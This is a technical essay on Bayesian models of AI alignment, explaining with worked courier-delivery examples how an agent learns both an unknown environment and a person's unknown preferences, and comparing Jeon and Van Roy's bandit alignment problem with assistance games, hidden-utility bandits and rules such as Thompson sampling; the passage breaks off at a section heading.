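# Alignment as Bayesian Learning about an Unknown Environment and Unknown Human Preferences

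## What does it mean to give an unknown a prior?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to act in the interests of the people it serves. In a Bayesian treatment, the agent does not know how the world responds to its actions or what the person wants. It gives each unknown a probability distribution, revises that distribution as evidence comes in, and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when choosing its actions. Most of the mathematics is decades old and comes from control theory, statistics and economics, but its use for alignment with both unknowns is recent. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) sets out a model in which the agent begins ignorant of both.

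The two unknowns are the environment parameter φ (phi), which determines how likely each outcome is after each action, and the preference parameter θ (theta), which determines how much the person values each outcome. The agent's prior for each unknown is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values before seeing any evidence. Updating the prior on evidence gives the posterior.

Suppose a program sends a small shop's parcels through a courier, who delivers some fraction of them by noon. That fraction is part of φ. How much the shop's owner cares about delivery by noon relative to the courier's fee is part of θ.

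### One true value

Suppose the courier's on-time rate, p, is 0.87, but this value is unknown to the program. A Bayesian treats p as a random variable by assigning probabilities to the values it might have. "Random" describes the program's uncertainty about p, even though p itself is fixed. This fits the formal definition of a random variable as a function that assigns a value to every possible way things could be. Only one of those ways is actual, and the probabilities represent the program's degree of belief in each.

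Nobody can rerun the world many times and count how often p comes out at 0.87, so a prior probability needs a definition that doesn't rely on frequency. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, uses the standard definition from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage: a person's probability for an event is the price that person thinks fair for a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. This price matches the classical probability wherever the classical definition applies, as with a roulette wheel. The prices must also be set so that no combination of bets the person would accept loses money whatever happens. For a finite set of events, that condition is enough to yield the usual rules of probability. Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling systems with partly unknown laws, points out that the prior can also be given a less demanding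 interpretation, as a set of weights that express how much each possible value of the parameter matters to the decision maker. The calculations are the same under both interpretations.

Uncertainty about p is separate from chance in the outcomes. Even if the program had the exact value of p, 0.87, it could not predict with certainty whether tomorrow's parcel would arrive by noon. More data reduces uncertainty about p but does not remove the 13 per cent chance that the parcel will arrive after noon.

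### An update with numbers

Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A value that starts with probability zero therefore stays at zero.

For a success rate, the convenient prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1) for p between 0 and 1, and a mean of α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is flat, with every rate equally likely. If the courier's on-time rate is p, the probability that it delivers eight parcels out of eight on time is p⁸. Multiplying the flat prior by p⁸ and rescaling gives the density 9p⁸, which is Beta(9,1), with mean 0.9. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that x successes in n tries turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α+x,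 β+n−x). Updating therefore means adding the successes to one count and the failures to the other. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution works the same way, with one count for each outcome.

| Evidence | Distribution for p | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that the next parcel is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 8 on time | Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
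| 72 of 80 on time | Beta(73,9) | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The last two rows give almost the same forecast for the next parcel, but the program is much less certain of the true rate after eight parcels than after eighty. After eight, it still assigns a probability of about 0.39 to the true rate being below 0.9, and another trial would be informative, whereas after eighty another trial would add very little. The agent has to keep the whole distribution because a single number for the next outcome doesn't show this difference.

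The prior also reduces the effect of small samples on the estimate. After eight successes in eight trials, the raw frequency is 1, but the flat prior gives an estimate of 0.90. A program that began with Beta(5,5), a prior centred on one half, would reach Beta(13,5) on the same evidence, with a mean of 0.72. After 72 successes in 80 trials, the gap between the two programs' estimates narrows from 0.18 to about 0.03.

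### Bandits, regret and Markov decision processes

An agent takes an *action* and observes an *outcome*. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the result is. A *policy* is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions.

The simplest problem in which gathering information competes with collecting reward is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. The agent has several actions, or arms, each with an unknown distribution of outcomes, and it pulls one arm at a time. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* gives an example in which a player divides twenty flips between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Learning which coin is better helps only if it leads to more heads within those twenty flips. A good player mostly flips the coin that currently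 looks better (exploitation), but now and then flips the other to check whether it is better than it seems (exploration).

*Regret* measures how much the agent loses by not knowing. It is the expected reward of always taking the best action minus the expected reward of the actions the agent took, summed over time:

Regret(T) = Σ (t = 1 to T) E[ r(best action) − r(action taken at t) ]

Suppose the shop can also use a second courier whose true rate is 0.70, and each on-time parcel earns a reward of 1. Each parcel sent to the worse courier then adds 0.17 to the regret. A program that never stops sending one parcel in ten to the worse courier loses 1.7 per hundred parcels, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Learning policies are usually judged by whether their regret grows more slowly than this, so that the average loss per step falls towards zero.

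The expectation in the formula can be taken in two ways. Frequentist regret holds the true rates fixed and averages only over chance in the outcomes and in the agent's choices. Bayesian regret, which Jeon and Van Roy use, also averages over the rates, weighted by the prior. The choice affects what counts as good performance. For fixed rates, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the best achievable regret grows like the logarithm of T, with a constant that is large when the arms are hard to tell apart. For Bayesian regret with K arms, they give a lower bound of order √(KT).

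In a bandit, nothing the agent does changes the situation it faces next. A *Markov decision process* drops that restriction. The system has a *state*, the agent's action affects which state comes next, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their example: the state includes what is in the customer's basket, the action is which product to advertise, and each advertisement may alter the basket and the customer's willingness to go on shopping. When the agent knows all the probabilities, finding the best policy is a matter of computation. The value V of a state s satisfies

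V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The best the agent can get from state s is the immediate reward R plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, the online shop may not know the customer's age or how close the customer is to leaving. Such a problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation and uses it to choose actions.

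### Time zero

The same framework can treat an unknown parameter as a hidden state that never changes. At time zero, just before the agent's first action, the priors are in place and φ and θ already have their true values. After that, the agent's probabilities for φ and θ change, but nothing it does alters their true values.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end. The agent gives each end a probability of one half of holding the reward. Its position changes with every step, but its probabilities stay the same until it reaches an end, when they jump to zero and one. The agent's position is a state, while the reward's location is a parameter that stays fixed throughout.

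Because the unknowns are fixed at time zero, a parcel from January gives the program as much information about p as a parcel from June, and the order of successes and failures is irrelevant. That is why the Beta update needed only two counts. If the courier's van is getting older and p is drifting down, the same counts are misleading, because Beta(73,9) gives a rate of 0.89, give or take 0.03, based on deliveries made when the van was new. The program would need a model of the drift, and its uncertainty might never go away. For a fixed parameter, however, Van Hee proves that the posterior in his model converges to a single value with probability one, under any strategy that keeps sampling each unknown part of the system forever. A program that gives up on the second courier after three late parcels doesn't meet this condition, so its posterior for that courier stays where those parcels left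 it.

It is harder to tell whether an unknown is fixed or changing when the unknown is a person's preferences. The economic theory paper *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) compares a person whose tastes evolve with a person who is gradually learning about a fixed taste. Choices at a single date cannot distinguish the two, so an agent that has just met its user cannot check whether a fixed θ is the right assumption.

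### Priors over the world, priors over wants

The practice of putting priors on the environment grew out of control theory. Duff and Barto credit Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, in 1959, with the central step of counting the agent's knowledge as part of the state. At Beta(9,1), handing over one more parcel leads to Beta(10,1) with probability 0.9 and to Beta(9,2) with probability 0.1. Those probabilities are known even though p is not, so a problem with unknown laws becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with known ones. The modern name for this, Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, goes back to Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002). The value of information needs no separate treatment, because knowing more means being in a better state. However, the number of these enlarged states grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Van Hee noted that even Martin's 1967 examples,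 with two states and two actions, were very time-consuming to compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, still describes the exact solution as intractable.

Priors over preferences came from economics. In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot dropped the usual assumption that people know their own utility function (the function that scores outcomes by how much a person prefers them) and let people learn it from experience, a theory they called adaptive utility. Houlding illustrates it with someone who must buy an apple or a banana for lunch and has never eaten a banana. To put numbers on this, suppose the apple is worth 6 and the banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1, so 5.5 on average. For one lunch, only the average matters, and the apple is the better choice. Over ten lunches, eating an apple every day gives a total of 60. Trying the banana on the first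 day and then sticking with whichever fruit is better gives 5.5 + 9 × 8 = 77.5 in expectation. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such exploration as an investment that yields information.

They also took fads as a sign that people are learning their own tastes. Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves have changed. That seems right, because someone who tires of a coat after two winters may well have liked it at first.

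Averaging over θ raises a difficulty that averaging over φ does not. Probabilities share a common scale, but doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Doubling only the banana-lover's numbers gives the apple 12 and the banana 20. Each possible person still ranks the fruits as before, but the averages are now 9 for the apple and 10.5 for the banana, so the single-lunch decision flips to the banana. The possible utility functions therefore need a shared scale before they can be averaged, and choices between fruits do not determine one.

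In adaptive utility, a person learns their own tastes. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an observer puts a prior on someone else's reward function and updates it from that person's behavior, assuming that people act more or less sensibly towards their goals. Stated preferences can also serve as the evidence. In a worked example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a machine update its beliefs about a hidden utility function on eight stated preferences and then on thirty. The average of the final posterior ranks the options as the true function does but still differs from that function, and further rankings would not remove the difference, because many utility functions produce the same rankings. The two lines of work stayed largely separate until researchers began to model a machine that serves a person. Assistance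 games gave the machine a prior over θ in an environment it already knew, and the bandit alignment problem of Jeon and Van Roy added the prior over φ.

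## How do two priors turn alignment into a learning problem?

Jeon and Van Roy change the ordinary bandit problem in two ways. The agent can ask a person questions as well as pull arms, and it never observes the reward it earns. They call the result a bandit alignment problem.

### The bandit alignment problem

The definition has six parts:

- A_e, a finite set of environment actions, such as handing a parcel to a particular courier.
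- A_h, a finite set of queries to the person.
- O, a finite set of observations, which contains both the possible outcomes in the world and the person's possible answers.
- ρ_φ(o | a), the probability of outcome o after environment action a, which depends on the environment parameter φ.
- ρ_θ(o | a), the probability of answer o to query a, which depends on the preference parameter θ. This is the response model.
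- R(a, o, θ), the reward, which depends on the action, the observation and the person's preferences.

At each step the agent chooses one action from either set and receives one observation. It tries to maximize its average reward over the long run.

The agent knows everything on this list except the values of φ and θ. It knows the reward function, so it can calculate how much a late parcel would matter to an owner with any given θ. It also knows the response model, so it can compare how likely an answer is under each possible θ and update by Bayes' rule. At time zero it has a prior for each unknown. (In Jeon and Van Roy's formula for the prior on φ, the symbol θ appears instead, evidently a slip.)

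The agent has to ask about the reward because it can't observe it. If it could see each arm's reward, it could find the best arm by pulling each one repeatedly and averaging the results, as in any bandit problem. But the shop's program sees only when a parcel arrives, which doesn't show how much the owner minds the wait.

The agent will ask questions without being instructed to. Each query has a negative reward, which stands for the person's time, so an agent that maximizes reward will ask when it expects the answer to increase its later reward by more than the query subtracts. It tries out arms it knows little about for the same reason. The two priors turn serving the person into a learning problem because learning about the world and learning about the person both help the agent achieve its single objective.

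The long-run average is barely affected by the questions such an agent asks. Five hundred questions, each with a penalty of 1, lower the average over a million steps by only 0.0005, and the effect vanishes as the horizon grows. Jeon and Van Roy therefore analyze regret, which sums the losses instead of averaging them.

### A courier with two unknowns

Their worked example is the Beta-Bernoulli case. It has N arms, each with its own query. Pulling arm a gives outcome 1 with probability φ_a and outcome 0 otherwise. The person answers arm a's query 1 ("yes") with probability θ_a and 0 ("no") otherwise. All 2N parameters have the flat prior Beta(1,1). A query gives a reward of −1. A pull gives a reward of θ_a if the outcome is 1 and 1−θ_a if it is 0.

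For the shop, let outcome 1 be a parcel that arrives by noon and outcome 0 one that arrives later. An owner with θ near 1 wants morning deliveries. An owner with θ near 0 wants afternoon ones, perhaps because the customers are out until lunchtime. For known φ and θ, the mean reward from a courier is

φθ + (1−φ)(1−θ) = ½ + 2(φ−½)(θ−½)

The second form makes it easier to see that the reward is above one half when the courier's habits and the owner's wishes lean the same way, and below one half when they lean in opposite directions.

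Suppose that a courier has delivered eight parcels out of eight by noon, so that the program's mean for φ is 0.9. The program has asked the owner nothing, so its mean for θ is still 0.5. If the two unknowns are independent, it can put the means into the formula, and the expected reward of sending the next parcel with this courier is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The program expects the same reward from a courier it has never used. Another eighty punctual parcels would make it more certain about φ but leave the expected reward at 0.5. If it asks eight questions and gets seven yeses, its mean for θ rises to 0.8 and the expected reward becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With seven noes, the mean for θ would be 0.2 and the expected reward 0.26, so this punctual courier would be a worse choice than an unknown one.

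The formula is symmetric, so a program that has learned the owner's wishes perfectly but nothing about the couriers also expects 0.5 from each of them. In this model, knowledge of either unknown is useless without some knowledge of the other.

The value of a single question also depends on this. After the eight punctual parcels, one yes would raise the mean for θ to 2/3 and the expected reward to 0.63. One no would lower the expected reward to 0.37, and the program would switch to an untried courier at 0.5. The program gives each answer a probability of one half, so asking raises the expected reward by about 0.067 per parcel. Asking also reduces the reward by 1 and uses a turn in which the program could have earned 0.5 by sending a parcel, so it takes 23 parcels to make up the loss. If the program had asked before trying any courier, neither answer would have changed the reward it expected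 from the next parcel.

The lesson from this example depends on a prior under which the person is as likely to want outcome 0 as outcome 1. Most shops want their parcels early, and a program that started with Beta(8,2) for θ would benefit from learning about punctuality from the first delivery. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, study a setting where knowledge of the world has some value by itself. Their arms are options such as restaurants, with separate scores for price, taste and service, and no user prefers a lower score on any of them. A learner can therefore narrow the choice without asking anybody, by discarding any restaurant that is worse than another on every score. But they prove that once at least two options remain, each better than the other on some score, any algorithm that ignores preferences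 has regret that grows in proportion to time for some users.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, the model that Jeon and Van Roy set out to improve on. A person and a robot act in the same Markov decision process. The initial state and a reward parameter θ are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches the robot about θ.

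In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1−θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this person and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But if the person does that with the robot watching, the robot will infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each.

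The person cannot teach in this way in the bandit alignment problem, because they are modeled as a fixed set of answer probabilities and cannot choose a more instructive answer. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately moved away from that model because it left out the incentive to teach, which Jeon and Van Roy's model leaves out again.

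Unlike the assistance game, Jeon and Van Roy's model allows the environment, φ, to be unknown. In the assistance game, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are part of the rules, which both players know. Making φ part of the state would not hide it, since both players see the state. Jeon and Van Roy object that neither humanity nor a superintelligent agent will ever fully identify the real environment, and that an agent should learn things about it that people do not know. In their model, neither the agent nor the person needs to know φ.

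The objection to the formal definition is fair, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did have ignorance of the environment in mind when they motivated it. They describe a person who shows a robot where the spare coffee is, and a robot that asks what the button with the steam symbol does. In both cases the robot learns about φ. The game they then defined leaves out this kind of learning, because its robot already knows what every button does.

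### Models that already had both unknowns

Jeon and Van Roy are wrong to write in their conclusion that nobody before them had addressed simultaneous exploration of the environment and of human preferences. The nearest counterexample is the model they built on, the hidden-utility bandit, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) define in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each arm of the bandit returns an item at random. The agent sees the item, but the definition states that it observes neither the utility function nor the arms' distributions over items. It can skip a pull to ask one of several teachers which of two items is better, and each question lowers its reward by an amount that depends on the teacher. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of utilities, including these deductions, so cumulative reward was also already part of the problem.

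Freedman and colleagues illustrate it with a program that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The items are three types of paper, the arms are three conferences, and the teachers are three professors whose judgement ranges from random to almost flawless. The researchers ran their algorithm, which plans when to ask a teacher and which one to ask, on twenty such problems of 1,000 steps each. It earned more discounted reward on average than programs that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. In this test, the only penalty for asking a question was the turn it used.

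*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier step towards this model by the same group, put a prior on the reward function and had the learner choose which teacher to ask. The learner had no arms to pull, so it had nothing to learn about the environment.

Other fields combined these two kinds of learning even earlier. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits Roijers and colleagues with a 2017 bandit algorithm that learns about the environment and the user at the same time and uses its uncertainty about the user to decide what to ask. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes beyond bandits, with a learner that keeps one posterior over how the environment moves between states and another over utilities, which it learns about from a person who compares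 two stretches of its behavior. In engineering design, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, alternate between running costly experiments and asking a decision-maker which of two results is better.

Jeon and Van Roy contribute a minimal version of the problem with explicit priors and proofs about how regret grows in it, which is less than they claim to contribute.

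### From answers to values

In the hidden-utility bandit, utilities belong to items and any arm may return any item, so one comparison can change the estimated value of every arm. In the Beta-Bernoulli case, each arm has separate, independent preference parameters, so learning that the owner likes morning deliveries from one courier reveals nothing about morning deliveries from another. Such independence is hard to believe of a real owner's preferences. Jeon and Van Roy say they make no claim for the Beta-Bernoulli reward function outside their example.

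A comparison also leaves out how much better one option is than another, which the agent needs to know. Suppose 80 per cent of the papers at one conference are about applications and 20 per cent are theory, while another has 20 per cent applications and 80 per cent benchmarks. With relevance scores of 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory, the first conference averages 6.6 and the second 5.6. If applications score 6 instead, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference is better. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so a program that has learned only the order cannot tell which conference to recommend.

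In Freedman and colleagues' model, the missing information comes from the teachers' mistakes. The probability that a teacher prefers item i to item j is

exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))]

where U is the utility and β measures how reliable the teacher is. A teacher with a very high β always picks the better item, and reveals only the order. A less reliable teacher errs more often when the two utilities are close, so the frequency of errors shows how large the gap is. Barnett and colleagues found for this reason that the less reliable teacher is often the more informative one to ask. Even then the agent learns only differences between utilities. Freedman and colleagues' simplest method gets from differences to values by using the known highest and lowest utility.

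Without such an anchor, no number of answers is enough to learn what a user prefers. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) study users who volunteer their priorities, as in a request for a "cheap and clean hotel". In their response model, adding the same constant to the weight of every objective leaves the probability of every request unchanged but can change which hotel is best. Suppose one hotel scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.6 for both. A user with weights 1 and 0 should take the first (0.9 against 0.6). A user whose weights are both higher by 2 should take the second (3.0 against 2.9). The two users make the same requests with the same probabilities, so a learner that estimates preferences from requests alone will keep choosing badly for one of them. Cao and colleagues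 prove that its regret can grow in proportion to time.

Their remedy is to let the learner see the user's overall rating after each choice, which fixes the constant. An agent that never sees its reward cannot use that remedy and depends entirely on the response model to connect answers to values. Jeon and Van Roy set the probability of a yes equal to the value θ. A program that asks the same question eighty times can therefore estimate the strength of the preference from the share of yeses, though a real owner would probably give the same answer every time.

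### Unknowns as hidden state

The models differ in which unknowns they treat as hidden state. In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, the hidden part is the law by which the environment moves. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, write the enlarged state as a pair ⟨s, h⟩ of the visible state and the history so far. The probability of moving to s′ after action a is then an average over the possible laws P, weighted by the posterior:

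P⁺(⟨s,h⟩, a, ⟨s′,has′⟩) = ∫ P(s,a,s′) p(P | h) dP

Here has′ is the history h followed by the latest action a and state s′. The reward function is known, so the agent doesn't need to ask anyone about it.

In the assistance game, the hidden part is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner who gives both players their strategies faces a partially observable process with |S| × |Θ| states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of possible preferences. It follows that some optimal pair of strategies uses nothing from the past except the current state and the robot's posterior for θ. In the two bandit problems with both unknowns, the hidden state combines the utilities and arm distributions for Freedman and colleagues, and θ and φ for Jeon and Van Roy.

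| Model | How the environment works | What the person wants | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive decision process | Unknown to the agent | Known reward function | None |
| Assistance game | Known to both players | Known only to the person | A player who can teach |
| Hidden-utility bandit | Unknown to the agent | Unknown to the agent | Several teachers, each with a reliability and a price |
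| Bandit alignment problem | Unknown to the agent | Unknown to the agent | A source of answers, at a price |

Jeon and Van Roy agree that alignment can be correctly described as a partially observable process, but they think this description has done harm. They argue that it leads researchers to consider only algorithms that solve such processes, exactly or approximately, and that these algorithms scale badly. They point out that an ordinary bandit is also a partially observable process, but practitioners hardly ever treat it as one.

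The number of possible belief states supports the worry about exact solutions. For a bandit with n arms and two outcomes, *Reinforcement Learning* gives this number as of order h²ⁿ after h steps. Jeon and Van Roy's experiments use 16 arms, hence 16 queries and 64 separate counts, which can take more than 10⁴⁶ combinations within the first hundred steps. Ordinary bandits with discounted rewards avoid this problem through the Gittins index, which scores each arm from its own record alone. The index doesn't work here because the value of a pull also depends on the answers to a query. Assistance games have been hard to solve too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a game in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together was previously intractable.

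Approximate solutions weaken the complaint. Guez, Silver and Dayan's planner repeatedly draws a possible environment from its current beliefs, simulates a run as if that environment were the true one, and averages the results. They applied it to a grid with infinitely many states, and its estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of runs grows. Freedman and colleagues used a planner from the same family on the conference problem, though the test was small, with three arms and three teachers. Researchers can describe the unknowns as hidden state without having to solve the resulting process. Jeon and Van Roy object more to a habit of research than to the model, since the method they recommend uses the same posterior over the same hidden pair and plans fewer steps ahead.

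### What independence assumes

The 0.5 calculation put the mean of φ and the mean of θ into the reward formula separately. That is legitimate only if the two are uncorrelated in the agent's beliefs. In general, the expected reward of an arm is

½ + 2(mean of φ − ½)(mean of θ − ½) + 2 Cov(φ, θ)

where the covariance Cov(φ, θ) is positive if the agent thinks that high values of φ and θ tend to go together. Jeon and Van Roy state that the φ's of different arms are independent and that the θ's of different queries are, but they never state that φ is independent of θ.

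The assumption matters a good deal. In the extreme case, the program is certain that θ equals φ, meaning that couriers deliver in the morning exactly as often as owners want them to. An untried courier is then worth 2/3 instead of 1/2. After eight punctual parcels, the expected reward is 0.84 without the program having asked any questions, because it has learned what the owner wants by observing the world.

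Cao, Shi and Shroff state and defend an independence assumption in both their papers. In the 2025 paper, they argue that one diner's tastes do not influence a restaurant's location or prices, and that the restaurant does not influence the diner's tastes. They make the same argument about hotels in the 2026 paper. It is a good argument that chance variation in a user's weights from one round to the next is unrelated to chance variation in the scores, which is all they need. The expected utility is then the sum, over the objectives, of the mean weight times the mean score.

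A Bayesian agent needs something stronger, because its probabilities describe its beliefs, and two things can be correlated in those beliefs even if neither influences the other. Suppose a courier delivers to a district of offices in the morning because that is when people are in. No single customer changed the timetable, but a program that sees the parcels arrive before noon still has some evidence about what a customer in that district is likely to want.

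Two separate assumptions keep such evidence out of the model. The priors are independent, and each observation bears on one unknown only: outcomes depend on φ, and answers depend on θ. The posterior then splits into two factors,

p(φ, θ | history) ∝ [ p(φ) × probability of the outcomes given φ ] × [ p(θ) × probability of the answers given θ ]

and the agent can keep one table of counts for the couriers and another for the owner. This is convenient, and for one owner and a handful of couriers it may do little harm. The price is that the agent will pay for answers that it could have inferred from what it had already seen. It also cannot find out that it is doing so. If the two factors are separate at time zero, they remain separate after every update, however many parcels and answers the program collects. To learn from the timetable what customers want, it would need a prior that connects the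 two from the start, for instance through a third unknown, the type of district, on which both φ and θ depend.

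## When should the agent act, explore or ask?

At each step the shop's program can send a parcel with the courier that looks best, try a courier it knows little about, or ask the owner a question. Nobody can compute the best sequence of choices for more than a handful of couriers, so the program needs a simpler rule that works from its current posterior. Such rules differ most in how they treat questions, because asking always reduces the immediate reward.

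### The price of a question

For the courier that delivered all eight of its parcels on time, whose mean for φ is 0.9, a first question raises the expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.567 per parcel. Asking reduces the reward by 1.5, counting the parcel not sent, so the program needs 22.5 parcels to make up that loss.

For any mean m above one half, the same calculation gives 9/(m − ½) parcels. That is 90 parcels for a courier with m = 0.6 and 18 for one who is certain to deliver by noon. Asking is therefore more worthwhile when the program already knows the courier well and many parcels remain. With twenty parcels left, it is not worth asking about the courier with m = 0.9.

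The second question is harder to value because its benefit depends on a possible third. After one yes, the program's mean for θ is 2/3. Another yes would raise it to 3/4, and a no would bring it back to 1/2, where this courier ties with an untried one. Neither answer gives the program a reason to switch, so the second question alone leaves the expected reward unchanged at 0.633. Suppose instead that the program asks a third question if the second answer is no. Two noes would make it switch, so this plan raises the expected reward by 0.013 per parcel. Asking the questions reduces the total reward by 2.13 on average, which the plan recovers after 160 parcels.

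A rule that values each observation only by how much it improves the next decision therefore stops asking too early. The *knowledge gradient* is such a rule. It adds an action's immediate reward to the expected improvement in the next decision, multiplied by the number of steps left. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show that it can fail even in a problem with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent's prior probability for 3/4 is at most 1/4. A single success on the uncertain arm cannot raise its expected reward above 1/2, so the expected improvement from trying it is zero and the agent never tries it, however long the horizon. In the shop, with every other courier untried, an agent following this rule asks one question about the punctual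 courier, gets a yes and never asks again as long as the mean for φ stays above one half.

### Explore first, exploit later

One remedy is to set aside a period for learning. Jeon and Van Roy's explore-then-exploit agent spends each of its first τ steps on the action it expects to be most informative, which in the Beta-Bernoulli case is the one it has tried least. After that it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. A/B testing works like this, and Jeon and Van Roy think the usual training of language models does too. The agent's regret grows at least in proportion to |A| + T, the number of actions plus the number of steps (their Theorem 3).

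The part that grows with |A| arises because the agent has to sample every action, including the hopeless ones. The part that grows with T comes from mistakes that it never corrects. A small case shows how large they are. Suppose two couriers always deliver by noon, and the program knows this. The owner may want morning deliveries from one and not from the other, with independent flat priors, so the better courier is worth 2/3 per parcel on average. The program asks n questions about each and then sticks with the courier that got more yeses. Its average loss on every later parcel is exactly

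1 / [6(n + 1)]

After one question about each courier, the loss is 0.083 per parcel. After a hundred, it is 0.0017, and it never reaches zero. The agent also loses 5/3 each time it asks a question instead of sending a parcel by the better courier.

| Questions about each courier | Total regret, 1 million steps | Total regret, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,983 | 165,350 |
| Best number for the horizon | 1,487 (n = 223) | 14,903 (n = 2,235) |

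With n fixed at 100, regret grows almost in proportion to time once the horizon T is long. If n grows like √T, regret is about 1.5√T. Theorem 3 holds because it fixes τ before letting T increase. It is a fair criticism of collecting feedback for a set period and then deploying the system indefinitely, but not of exploring first in general, since a designer who knows roughly how long the system will run can choose an exploration phase of suitable length.

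Repeating a fixed phase at regular intervals does not help. Jeon and Van Roy prove that an agent with at least a probability δ of asking in every stretch of τ steps has regret of at least δT/τ over T steps. For example, an agent that always asks once every thousand steps loses at least a thousandth of a unit per step on average, forever, even after the answers stop being useful. The same problem affects rules that try every action with some fixed minimum probability. The agent has to keep asking, but less and less often, because any finite number of answers leaves some chance of a lasting mistake.

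### Thompson sampling never asks

*Thompson sampling* is among the most successful rules for ordinary bandits. The agent chooses each action with the probability that that action is best, given what it has seen. Equivalently, it draws one possible world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that world. The agent occasionally gives parcels to a courier who might still be the best, but hardly ever to one who is almost certainly worse.

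Under this rule, the agent never asks a question in the bandit alignment problem. A query yields a reward of −1 and the worst possible courier yields 0, so in every world the agent might draw, the best action is to send a parcel. The agent keeps learning about φ but learns nothing about θ. Its mean estimate of every θ stays at 1/2, every courier has an expected reward of 0.5, and regret grows in proportion to time, as Jeon and Van Roy's Theorem 5 states. With 16 couriers, the best one has an average reward of 0.804, so the loss is about 0.30 per step.

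Their Lemma 4 makes the stronger claim that Thompson sampling always chooses uniformly among the arms. That is true at time zero, and always with two arms, but it fails with three or more once the agent has learned something about φ. Suppose the program has found that one of three couriers delivers before noon exactly half the time. This courier is worth 0.5 to any owner, so it is the best only if both of the others are worth less than 0.5. The probability of that is 1/4, so Thompson sampling picks it a quarter of the time and each of the others three-eighths of the time. With 16 couriers, the probability of picking it falls to 1 in 32,768. Thompson sampling comes to favour couriers with extreme habits, who could be very good or very bad for this owner. The theorem still holds because the program cannot yet tell whether those couriers are good or bad for the owner.

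Rules based on *upper confidence bounds* fail for the same reason. They choose the action with the highest plausible reward, and that action is never a question. Russo and Van Roy had described this weakness ten years earlier with a "revealing action", of which a question to a person is a noisy version. In their example, one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An additional arm never gives more than 1/2, but its reward identifies the winning arm. Thompson sampling never pulls that additional arm. With K = 100, it tries 49.5 losing arms on average before it finds the winner, whereas a single pull of the revealing arm loses less than 1 in reward.

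### A ratio of regret to information

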